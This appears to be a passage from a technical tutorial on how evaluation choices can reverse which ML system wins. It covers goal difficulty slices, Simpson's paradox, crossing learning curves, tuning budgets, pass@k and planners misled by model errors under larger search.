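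For the TwoRoom checkpoints, $z$ is 2.2 on near goals and −4.7 on far goals. The near-goal result is the weaker of the two, so it sets the p-value for the reversal, which is 0.012. The exact coin-toss calculation is safer because near goals have only 14 discordant pairs. It gives one-sided p-values of 0.029 for the lead on near goals and 0.00004 for the loss on far goals. The p-value for the reversal is the larger of these, 0.029.

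That p-value is below 0.05, but it can be taken at face value only if this pair of checkpoints was chosen in advance. Three checkpoints make three possible pairs, and multiplying by three to correct for this gives 0.086. The earlier checkpoint's advantage on far goals is well supported, and so is the interaction. The retrained checkpoint's advantage on near goals is less certain, which makes the reversal equally uncertain because it depends on that advantage. Even a well-supported reversal would apply only to these checkpoints, since each comes from a single training run.

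A reversal usually takes more data to establish than an interaction. Suppose A leads by 6 points on easy goals and trails by 6 on hard ones, and the systems disagree on a fifth of the goals in each slice. For 80% power, the interaction test needs about 210 goals per slice, and the reversal test needs about 460. If A instead leads by 3 points and trails by 15, the interaction test needs about 90 goals per slice, but the reversal test needs nearly 1,400, almost entirely because the 3-point lead is so hard to detect.

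*Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, by Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues, advises readers to disbelieve apparent reversals in general, because in medicine they have usually failed to replicate consistently. Results may reverse more often for learned systems than for drugs, since designers often trade short-range precision for long-range planning or vice versa. But a reversal noticed in 50 goals per slice still needs a second test on fresh goals.

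### Significant in one slice only

Researchers often skip the interaction test and compare p-values instead. They find a significant lead on hard goals and none on easy goals, and conclude that the method helps only when the task is hard. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post on this mistake, gives a counterexample. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another an effect of 10 with the same standard error. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

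Two effects can be almost the same size even when only one is significant. *Introduction to Trial-Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a drug reduces deaths by 27% among 500 older patients and by 29% among 260 younger ones. Only the result for the older patients is significant, because there are more of them. The test for a difference between the two effects gives p = 0.89.

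The mistake is easy to make at the sample sizes common in planning research. In the running example, A is 6 points better, and a test on 200 paired goals has a 48% chance of detecting the difference. If A has the same 6-point lead on both easy and hard goals, and the experimenter runs 200 of each, the lead will be significant for one set of goals and not the other about half the time.

Hudson and Shojaie show that data cannot establish the claim "an effect here and none there", because no finite amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. They replace it with a claim that data can support, that one effect is larger than the other by at least a stated factor. For a success rate, the experimenter can instead state in advance the largest lead that would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

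A reader who relies on the 0.05 cut-off would dismiss the retrained checkpoint's 16-point lead on Singh's near goals (p = 0.057) and conclude that the checkpoint is no better on near goals and much worse on far ones.

### How the mix of goals decides the winner

A benchmark that reports a single success rate has already chosen how many easy and hard goals to include. If a fraction $w$ of the goals are far, the retrained checkpoint's overall lead in points is

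$$16(1-w)-34w=16-50w,$$

which is zero when $w$ = 0.32.

| Share of far goals | Retrained checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | Retrained checkpoint's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 78% | +16 points |
| 25% | 75.5% | 72% | +3.5 points |
| 32% | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 57% | 66% | −9 points |
| 100% | 20% | 54% | −34 points |

Two laboratories could therefore test the same checkpoints without error and report different winners if one had a quarter of its goals far away and the other had half. The estimate that the winner changes at 32% far goals is rough. Given the uncertainty in both leads, its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 52%. The estimate also depends on the step limit. With 150 steps for far goals, where the retrained checkpoint trails by 54 points, it falls to 23%.

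Testing more goals in the same proportions does not help, because it only makes the average for that mix more precise. The right mix depends on how people will use the system. If nobody knows that, the separate rates for near and far goals are more useful than any average of them.

Results on language-model benchmarks can likewise depend on the mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports simulations that repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions at random, balanced by subject, or in the proportions of each of two existing evaluations. Changing the mix shifted scores, reversed some comparisons between pairs of models and changed which model a user would select, even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

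A scoring formula can also change the mix of tasks without changing the list. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents try to make programs run faster. The benchmark combines the results with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. In each submission, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. In one model's score, a single near-total failure accounted for a third of the weight. Penalising failures heavily can be sensible, but two submissions may then differ in rank because of a handful of tasks.

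### Simpson's paradox

The change of winner at 32% resembles Simpson's paradox but has a different cause. In Simpson's paradox, one system is better in every subgroup but worse overall. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) gives an example with two groups of 80 cases. The first group has 40 successes and the second has 32, although the first has the lower success rate in both subgroups. This can happen because the groups contain different proportions of easy and hard cases.

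Comparing the retrained checkpoint with the released weights could produce the paradox. The retrained checkpoint has the higher measured rate on both near goals (94% against 84%) and far goals (20% against 12%). Suppose one laboratory tests the released weights on 80 near goals and 20 far ones, while another tests the retrained checkpoint on 50 of each. At those rates, the released weights would score 69.6% and the retrained checkpoint 57%, so the released weights would appear almost 13 points ahead despite being behind at both distances.

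Paired goals prevent this. When both systems attempt the same goals and every goal counts equally for both, the overall lead is

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k,$$

where $w_k$ is slice $k$'s share of the goals and $\Delta_k$ is the lead within it. If every $\Delta_k$ is positive, so is their weighted average. The paradox can return if the experimenter drops crashed or unfinished episodes for one system only, or compares a new result with a published one from a different mix of goals.

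Some authors use the name "Simpson's paradox" more broadly. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes an unbalanced mix of subgroups that agree with one another from effects that really differ between subgroups, but counts both. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the name to the second case, in a study of when a language-model agent benefits from extra computation before it acts. Extra computation helps when the agent is uncertain because it has several good options, but can make the outcome worse when the agent is uncertain because it lacks information.

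In their simplified model, uncertainty predicts a benefit with slope $\beta$ in the first kind of situation and a harm with slope $-\alpha$ in the second. The overall relationship changes sign when the share of the second kind reaches

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Replacing $\beta$ and $\alpha$ with the TwoRoom leads of 16 and 34 points gives 0.32 again, because both calculations are the same weighted average. Pairing the goals does not prevent this kind of sign change, because the sign really does differ between the slices.

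### Floors and ceilings

The retrained checkpoint missed only three near goals, so no other system could have beaten it there by more than 6 points. The released weights solved 12% of far goals, so no other system could have scored more than 12 points lower there. When two systems both score near 0% or both score near 100%, their rates must be similar even if one is much more capable, so a tie is little evidence of which is better.

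*Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared world models on the same goals, with 200 goals for each of three planning seeds. In TwoRoom, the paper's model succeeded on 99.3% of goals 50 steps away, while LeWorldModel succeeded on 61.5%. At 100 steps the rates were 92.5% and 27%. The lead grew from 38 to 66 points, an interaction without a reversal. The best of the other methods succeeded on 94.8% of goals at 50 steps, so no model could have led it by more than 5.2 points there.

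A more distant goal is not always harder. In the same comparison, LeWorldModel succeeded on 51.3% of Cube goals at 50 steps and 54.2% at 100. Experimenters studying difficulty should check that success falls as goals get more distant.

Ceilings and floors can also create an interaction that depends on the choice of measure. If A halves B's failure rate in both slices, from 10% to 5% on easy goals and from 60% to 30% on hard ones, its lead grows from 5 to 30 percentage points, but the ratio of failure rates stays the same. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns that this choice complicates the search for interactions when outcomes are successes and failures. A reversal appears whichever of these measures is used, because the system with the higher success rate also has the lower failure rate and the better odds.

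Easy goals become less useful as systems improve, because goals that every system solves take computing time without showing which system is better. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the easiest items in a benchmark saturate first and then no longer distinguish the best systems. In the statistical analysis in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a benchmark's age and test set size had the most consistent associations with saturation. A short pilot can show at which distances either system could win.

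### Slices chosen after seeing the results

Distance is a safe way to define difficulty because the experimenter knows it before either system runs. Using past results can be unsafe, for example if someone splits Singh's 50 near goals by whether the earlier checkpoint solved them and calls the 11 it missed "hard".

| | Goals | Earlier checkpoint | Retrained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" (earlier checkpoint succeeded) | 39 | 100% | 92% |
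| "Hard" (earlier checkpoint failed) | 11 | 0% | 100% |

The retrained checkpoint appears 8 points worse on easy goals and 100 points better on hard ones. The apparent reversal arises because goals were labeled easy if the earlier checkpoint solved them and hard if it failed, so that checkpoint can't do worse on the easy goals or better on the hard ones. Slicing this way will produce the same pattern for any two systems that each solve at least one goal the other fails, even if they are equally good.

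Averaging over several systems reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) defines difficulty by the average score of the four language models under study, and tests whether a model scores higher on tasks where it behaves consistently from run to run. Consistent behaviour went with higher scores for three of the four models on the 132 easy tasks, but with scores 4 to 6 points lower for three of the four on the 36 hard tasks. This reversal is weak evidence because the hard tasks were by definition those with average scores below 40%, and the comparisons among them involved groups as small as nine tasks.

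If no measure such as distance is available, the experimenter can define difficulty using a third system or separate runs that do not count in the comparison. The experimenter also needs to fix the cut-offs between slices in advance. In Singh's far-goal test with 150 steps, the retrained checkpoint reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Moving the boundary after seeing those rates could make the far slice look much better or worse.

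### Many slices

With enough slices, the weaker system will lead in at least one by luck. In the running example, B has a 13% chance of leading on 50 goals even though A is better by 6 points. If a benchmark has ten slices of 50 goals and A has the same advantage in all of them, B has about a 75% chance of leading in at least one.

Rankings by difficulty can exaggerate such small differences. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) labels its office tasks easy, medium or hard and evaluates 16 systems on them. Gemini 3.8 Flash led at every level, but the order below it changed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied overall at 81.26%, yet ranked second and ninth on hard tasks.

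Those two ranks differ by seven tasks out of 148. Because the models tied overall, GPT-5.6 Sol must have been seven tasks ahead on the easy and medium tasks combined. A seven-task gap is significant at the 5% level under the exact McNemar test only if the models disagreed on nine or fewer hard tasks, splitting them 8–1 or 7–0. Even then, the test would not account for the many other pairs of models and difficulty levels that someone could have picked out.

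A simple, conservative test for a reversal somewhere among $K$ slices takes the smallest one-sided p-value in A's favour and the smallest in B's favour, then multiplies the larger of the two by $K$. With ten slices, significance at the 0.05 level requires at least one slice in each direction with a one-sided p-value of 0.005 or less. An 8–0 split meets this threshold, but a 7–0 split does not.

Some sign changes are too widespread to be explained by the number of slices tested. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation in six environments with three language models, for 18 slices in total. The correlation was significant at the 5% level in 13 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about one. On a fact-checking task, the correlation was −0.156 for one model and +0.428 for another, both significant. The sign mattered in practice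 because using extra computation in the wrong situations lowered success by 23 to 37 points where the correlation was strong.

*Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) offers a more powerful way to claim signs in several slices at once. It first tests whether any reversal exists and, if so, identifies the slices whose signs the data support, while controlling the overall rate of false claims. Gail and Simon's test gives p = 0.088 for a reversal in data they analysed in 1985, and the newer first-stage test gives p = 0.040 on the same data. An experimenter who didn't choose between such tests in advance can't treat the smaller value as confirmation.

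## How training and tuning budgets change which method wins

Which of Singh's TwoRoom checkpoints won depended on the distance to the goal, and testing both distances took little compute. Training and tuning budgets can also change which method wins, but experimenters often have only enough compute for the smaller budget, so they never see the result at the larger one.

### Crossing learning curves

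Suppose that two methods reach the following success rates after $C$ units of training compute:

$$R_{\text{fast}}(C)=\frac{0.6\,C}{C+1},\qquad R_{\text{slow}}(C)=\frac{0.7\,C}{C+4}.$$

The number in front of $C$ is the ceiling the method approaches as compute grows, and the number added to $C$ is the budget at which it reaches half that ceiling.

| Training compute | Fast method | Slow method | Fast method's lead |
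|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 14.0% | +16.0 points |
| 4 | 48.0% | 35.0% | +13.0 points |
| 8 | 53.3% | 46.7% | +6.7 points |
| 17 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0 |
| 50 | 58.8% | 64.8% | −6.0 points |
| 200 | 59.7% | 68.6% | −8.9 points |

At any budget below 17 units, an accurate test will favor the fast method, which has the lower ceiling. Adding seeds or goals only increases confidence in that result, because the fast method really is better at those budgets.

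For ceilings $A_1<A_2$ and halfway budgets $m_1$ and $m_2$, setting the two curves equal gives the crossing point:

$$C^*=\frac{A_1m_2-A_2m_1}{A_2-A_1}=\frac{2.4-0.7}{0.1}=17.$$

The curves cross only if the method with the lower ceiling starts more steeply, meaning $A_1/m_1$ exceeds $A_2/m_2$. The formula divides by the difference between the ceilings, so small errors in the ceilings move the crossing a long way. If each ceiling in the example is uncertain by 0.02, the crossing could be anywhere from 11 to 30 units.

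At budgets between 12 and 25 units, the methods are within 3 points of each other, so two small studies in this range can disagree by chance even if they use the same budget.

### Which design choices raise the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves of this kind to reinforcement learning on language models. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. They used the form

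$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the budget that yields half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $R_0=0$ and $B=1$, it reduces to the curves in the example. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems.

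| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe (768 attempts per update, answers up to 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. The fitted curves for the two answer lengths cross near 35,000 GPU-hours if both started from a success rate of 0.3, and near 28,000 if both started from 0.4. Researchers who stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the shorter answers.

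Repeating the standard recipe three times moved the fitted ceiling by at most 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues allow an error of 0.02. The ceilings for the two answer lengths differ by only 0.035, so if the higher one were 0.02 too high and the lower one 0.02 too low, the curves would never cross. But the run with longer answers did overtake the other when training continued, both on held-out problems and on separate benchmarks, so the evidence does not rest on the fit alone.

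In the early experiments, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a common formula for turning rewards into weight updates, with either of two newer formulas raised it by a large margin too. Changing how the rewards were scaled before an update made little difference.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of two more choices. The main text reports similar ceilings for two ways of overlapping training with generating new attempts, but an appendix lists this overlap among the few choices that shift the ceiling. The abstract lists the curriculum among choices that mainly affect speed, but in the experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved raised the ceiling.

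Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, and the runs differed mainly in speed. The precision change, which had added 9 points in the early experiments, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one. So the effect of a design choice on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. The early estimates are also less reliable, because those recipes became unstable after a few thousand GPU-hours and left only short curves to fit.

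### How well early results predict late ones

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. In the 16,000-hour runs, fits to the first 8,000 hours also predicted the rest well.

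These are good predictions, but each extends the budget only by a factor of two, and only for recipes that stayed stable. Predicting a crossing from much smaller budgets is harder because the early part of a curve contains little information about its ceiling. In the opening example, the slow method scores 14.0% at 1 unit and 23.3% at 2 units. Fitting the curve to those two points gives the correct ceiling of 0.70. If the second measurement is one percentage point too high, the fitted ceiling is 0.93, and if it is one point too low, the fitted ceiling is 0.55. Because 0.55 is below the fast method's ceiling, measuring one point too low would reverse the predicted winner.

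Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the data favour a curve with a ceiling at all. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. To the first 200 steps they fitted both the sigmoid above and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling:

$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

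The straight-line and sigmoid formulas both explained more than 99% of the variation on average and often looked almost identical. They diverged when training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened out, as the sigmoid predicted, on the average score and several individual benchmarks. Both formulas predicted mathematics and average scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

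A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists, and weaker evidence of where it is. This doesn't refute the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their long runs, which did level off. But they fitted it to success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and results on other tests can differ. In their small-batch runs, success on the held-out problems kept rising while benchmark scores stalled.

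### Attempts per problem

Group-relative reinforcement learning needs several attempts, or rollouts, at each training problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured how many to generate when the total is fixed. That total is

$$C=B_p\,n\,M,$$

the number of problems per batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of updates. More rollouts per problem therefore mean fewer updates or fewer problems. The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models. In the main ones, the starting model solved 30 to 60% of its attempts at the easy problems and at most 6% at the hard ones.

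With 32 problems per batch, runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, and runs with more rollouts overtook them. On easy problems, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the total budget until it reached 512, and 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, it stopped rising sooner, and runs with 512 rollouts finished below runs with fewer. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that on hard problems many of the extra rollouts go to problems the model never solves, which provide no learning signal. More frequent updates on the solvable problems are then a better use of the budget.

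The best number of rollouts also depends on the measure of success. Best@4 is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, and worst@4 is the share solved all four times. On easy problems, the best number of rollouts was higher for worst@4 than for best@4, and on hard problems it was lower. Someone who wants reliable answers could therefore choose different settings from someone who wants at least one correct answer, even at the same budget.

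The result on easy problems is better supported than the one on hard problems, because varying the number of rollouts changed the score by up to 9.2% on easy problems and only 3.1% on hard ones. Each score comes from four attempts at 300 problems, so sampling noise alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The optimum at each budget is also based on the highest scores across many runs, some of which are high partly by chance.

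Khatri and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem hardly changed their curves, which seems to show the opposite. But they kept the total number of attempts per update fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems, and they covered a much narrower range. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues fixed the total in the same way, the best split for easy problems still shifted towards more attempts per problem as the number of updates grew.

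### Tuning trials and the expected best score

Experimenters usually report the best score from their tuning trials, so the reported score depends on how many trials they ran. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, so that readers can compare methods at any tuning budget.

Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one random trial scores at most $v$, and $F(v^-)$ the probability that it scores below $v$. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

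$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }n]=\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big].$$

Suppose that method A scores 0.60 at every setting, while method B scores 0.70 at a fifth of its settings and 0.50 at the rest. If we try $n$ settings chosen independently at random, B's expected best score is $0.70-0.20\times0.8^n$.

| Trials per method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.572 |
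| 3 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.679 |

On average, A loses its lead at the fourth trial, but with four trials B still has a 41% chance of finding no good setting and finishing at 0.50. B needs 14 trials to have a 95% chance of finding a good setting. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only two trials, and B for someone who can run twenty.

Extra trials also raise the best score by luck, even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary by a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the best of 20 trials averages 3.5 points higher than the best of 5. An experimenter can remove this advantage by retraining each method's chosen settings with new seeds and reporting only those results.

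A larger tuning budget doesn't always change the winner. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* compares variants of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as success. It used about 27,000 training runs to test roughly 64 random settings per method on each of 14 tasks. For each tuning budget, the paper plots the expected score of the best single setting for a group of tasks.

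On the seven tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling simulated joints, one variant, which learns from multi-step returns computed on stored experience, led at every budget. On the seven tasks with a fixed list of actions, the curves for standard soft actor-critic and most variants overlapped almost completely. PQN, a different algorithm included for reference, gained the most from extra trials.

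At least within this search, the leader's advantage on continuous tasks therefore does not depend on how much tuning the user does. The paper centred its search range on settings tuned for standard soft actor-critic, and a different centre could change the order. That choice favoured the standard algorithm, so it does not explain why the new variant won. The right-hand end of such a curve is also less reliable than the left, because with 64 settings the point for 64 trials is the score of the single best one.

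### A reversal between 50 and 100 queries

Bayesian optimisation is an alternative to choosing tuning trials at random. It uses a statistical model to predict how well untested candidates will do, and an acquisition rule to decide which one to test next. A greedy rule picks the candidate with the best prediction. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it explores more.

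*Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) compared these rules on GDSC2, a collection of measurements of how cancer cells respond to drugs. The score is how often a rule tests the best candidate before it runs out of queries. The greedy rule was 5.0 points ahead with 50 queries, but UCB was 3.5 points ahead with 100. On HPO-B, a benchmark for tuning machine-learning models, the greedy rule ranked first with 20 queries and last with 100.

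An average over budgets can then favour either rule. On GDSC2, UCB leads overall if more than 59% of the tests use 100 queries, and the greedy rule leads if fewer do. Thomas proves more generally that when the lead changes sign between two conditions, some mixture of them produces any average between the two leads, as with near and far goals. This matters because 98% of the 40 papers that Thomas reviewed never varied the query budget relative to the number of candidates.

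The evidence for the GDSC2 reversal is weaker than Thomas suggests. Another rule in the paper has a standard error of 2.0 points on this benchmark over 50 seeds. If the greedy rule and UCB have the same standard error and their results are uncorrelated, their leads are only 1.8 and 1.2 standard errors, and the test for a reversal gives p ≈ 0.11. On HPO-B, UCB's lead of about 9.5 points with 100 queries is much more convincing. But the greedy rule's lead with 20 queries cannot be large, because it found the best candidate only 6.4% of the time.

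Thomas also tried to predict the sign in advance, from the score

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{candidates}}\times(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the model's initial predictions and the true results. A high score means that there are many queries or that the predictions are poor, and exploration should then pay off. In a preregistered test, the score predicted the better rule in 27 of 40 new conditions. That is 67.5%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 80%, against a target of 90%. The reasoning is plausible, but the score is not yet accurate enough to replace a comparison at the budget of interest.

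### One attempt or many

Language models have a similar budget after training, the number of attempts they may make at a problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which is the expected best of $k$ trials that each score 0 or 1.

Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning raises that to 0.8 on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% and the base model 20%. With three attempts they are almost level, at 49.6% and 48.8%. With four, the base model leads by 59.0% to 49.9%. As attempts increase further, the base model approaches 100%, while the trained model never exceeds 50%.

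Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts and worse when given many, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues recount. The finding began a dispute over whether such training teaches models new ways to reason or only makes them use some of their existing ones more often.

Several replies reported gains with many attempts too. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that prolonged training increased the range of problems a model could solve. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to check its answers and try again within a single response. The trained model beat its base model with one attempt and with up to 32. This is evidence against a crossing at small $k$, but a base model could still overtake its trained version at several hundred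 attempts.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts and found both outcomes. The more common one, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. On a set of competitive programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus coding moved pass@1024 in opposite directions. Each of these two models comes from a single training run, so another seed might give a different result.

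Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If training lowers the success rate on such a problem from 0.1% to 0.01%, pass@1 barely changes, but the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts falls from 64% to 10%. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% has no visible effect on pass@1024. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. A gain or loss at large $k$ is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has learned a new strategy.

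They also compared the strategies in 16 responses per question before and after training. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy absent from the base model's responses to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model couldn't have produced these strategies, because a strategy it uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16.

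Lucky guesses also complicate the comparison. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues showed that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model solves more problems.

The base model's advantage at large $k$ is useful only when something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt. For a user who sees a single answer, pass@1 is the relevant comparison.

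### When only small budgets are affordable

An experimenter with 8 units of compute in the opening example will find the fast method ahead by 6.7 points. Testing checkpoints saved at 2 and 4 units takes little extra compute and shows that the lead has fallen from 16.7 to 13.0 to 6.7 points. This suggests that the slow method may overtake with more compute, but doesn't prove it. If the slow method's ceiling were also 0.6, the lead would fall from 20.0 to 18.0 to 13.3 points, but the fast method would always stay ahead.

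Checkpoints from the middle of a run can stand in for shorter runs only if the training schedule does not depend on the planned length. Many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint saved before that drop will usually score worse than a complete short run. Khatri and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. Checkpoints from one run also share a random seed, so ten of them cannot replace ten runs with different seeds.

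If the experimenter fits curves to predict which method will win at a larger budget, the uncertainty of the crossing point matters more than the best estimate. The experimenter can measure it by resampling the training seeds, refitting both curves each time, and recording where, if anywhere, they cross. The resulting range will often be wide, and if many of the refitted curves never cross, the data do not support a prediction. It also helps to fit the curves to only the first half of the compute and check the prediction against the second half, and to repeat the fit with a formula that has no ceiling. If the two formulas predict different winners, only a longer run can show which prediction is right.

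The experimenter can use the tuning trials already run to compute each method's expected best score for every smaller number of trials. Comparing these scores shows, without any further training, whether the ranking depends on the tuning budget.

The claim should then state the budgets tested. The data in the example support the claim that the fast method led by 6.7 points after 8 units of training and that its lead was shrinking. They don't support the broader claim that the fast method is better, which is false above 17 units.

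## How the amount of search at decision time changes which planner wins

Changing how many action sequences a planner scores takes much less effort than changing its training, because the experimenter only has to rerun the test episodes with the same weights. Extra search can help one planner a lot and another hardly at all, so their ranking can reverse without any retraining.

### Why more search can make a plan worse

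A planner chooses action sequences by score because it can't observe their true outcomes in advance. A larger search is more likely to include a sequence that works, but it is also more likely to include one that fails yet scores very well because the model is wrong about it. The planner will then choose the one that fails.

Suppose that 1% of the random sequences planner A considers would reach the goal, and that another 0.1% are false successes, which fail but outscore every real success. A executes the sequence with the best score. With $n$ sequences, it succeeds if it draws at least one real success and no false ones, which has probability

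$$0.999^n-0.989^n.$$

Only 0.2% of planner B's sequences would reach the goal, but its model produces no false successes, so B succeeds with probability $1-0.998^n$.

| Sequences scored | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 57% | 18% |
| 300 | 70% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 86% |
| 9,000 | 0% | 100% |

A's success rate peaks at about 72% with 240 sequences, and B overtakes it at about 480. CEM could do worse than this simple search because each round samples new sequences near the previous round's best scorers, so one false success can cause later rounds to sample mostly around it.

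Smaller errors are less harmful. If true quality and scoring error are both normally distributed and independent, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, a sequence that scores $x$ above average is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x$$

better than average. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better sequence, so more search keeps helping. It does harm when the errors are rare and very large, as in the example.

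Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, found an error of this kind in LeWorldModel on Cube, where a robot arm must move a cube to a goal position. The planner chose a plan with a predicted cost of 2.87. Executing the plan and encoding the resulting image gave a true cost of 227.16, and the plan failed. The same search also scored a plan with a predicted cost of 55.00 and a true cost of 81.32, which succeeded from the same starting state.

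In a second case, the error came from the distance measure. It ranked a plan that left the cube 10.0 cm from the goal above one that left it 1.5 cm away, even when it used images of the real outcomes, so a perfect predictor would not have corrected the choice. Zeng and colleagues picked these cases from failed episodes, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often.

### Deeper search in game trees

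Computer scientists first studied this problem in games. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently showed that looking further ahead can make a game-playing program's decisions worse. Nau called the effect pathology. Both analysed minimax, the standard method, which scores the positions at the end of the search and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move.

A simple version of the argument uses a game with two moves in every position. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If 38.2% of positions at the bottom of the tree are lost and their values are independent, the share is the same at every level above. Let $u$ be the probability that the program judges a lost position to be won, and $v$ the probability that it judges a won position to be lost. One level higher, these become

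$$u'=1-(1-v)^2,\qquad v'=0.236\,u^2+0.764\,u(1-v).$$

The first formula applies to lost positions, where both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. Misjudging either of those makes the lost position look won. In the second formula, 0.236 is the share of won positions in which both moves win. If the program misjudges 10% of the positions it scores directly, it misjudges 14% after searching two moves ahead, 19% after four and 25% after six.

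Yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. Nau and Beal both later showed that the harm from deeper search can disappear when neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, as they do in most real games. A scoring function that is more accurate near the end of the game helps too. Whether more search helps or harms a program with imperfect scores therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

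With more search, CEM usually evaluates more candidates without looking further ahead, so the game-tree result does not apply to it directly. However, CEM and game-tree search both take the best of many imperfect scores, which favours scores that are too high.

### A perfect search for the wrong target

More search also fails to help when the model is exact but the target is wrong. Liu and colleagues prove this with a small example. The state lies on the curve $(s,s^2)$, and the goal is at $s=2$. Each action increases $s$ by between 0 and 1/8, and the planner chooses five actions at a time. It minimises the squared distance to the goal,

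$$D(s)=(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2.$$

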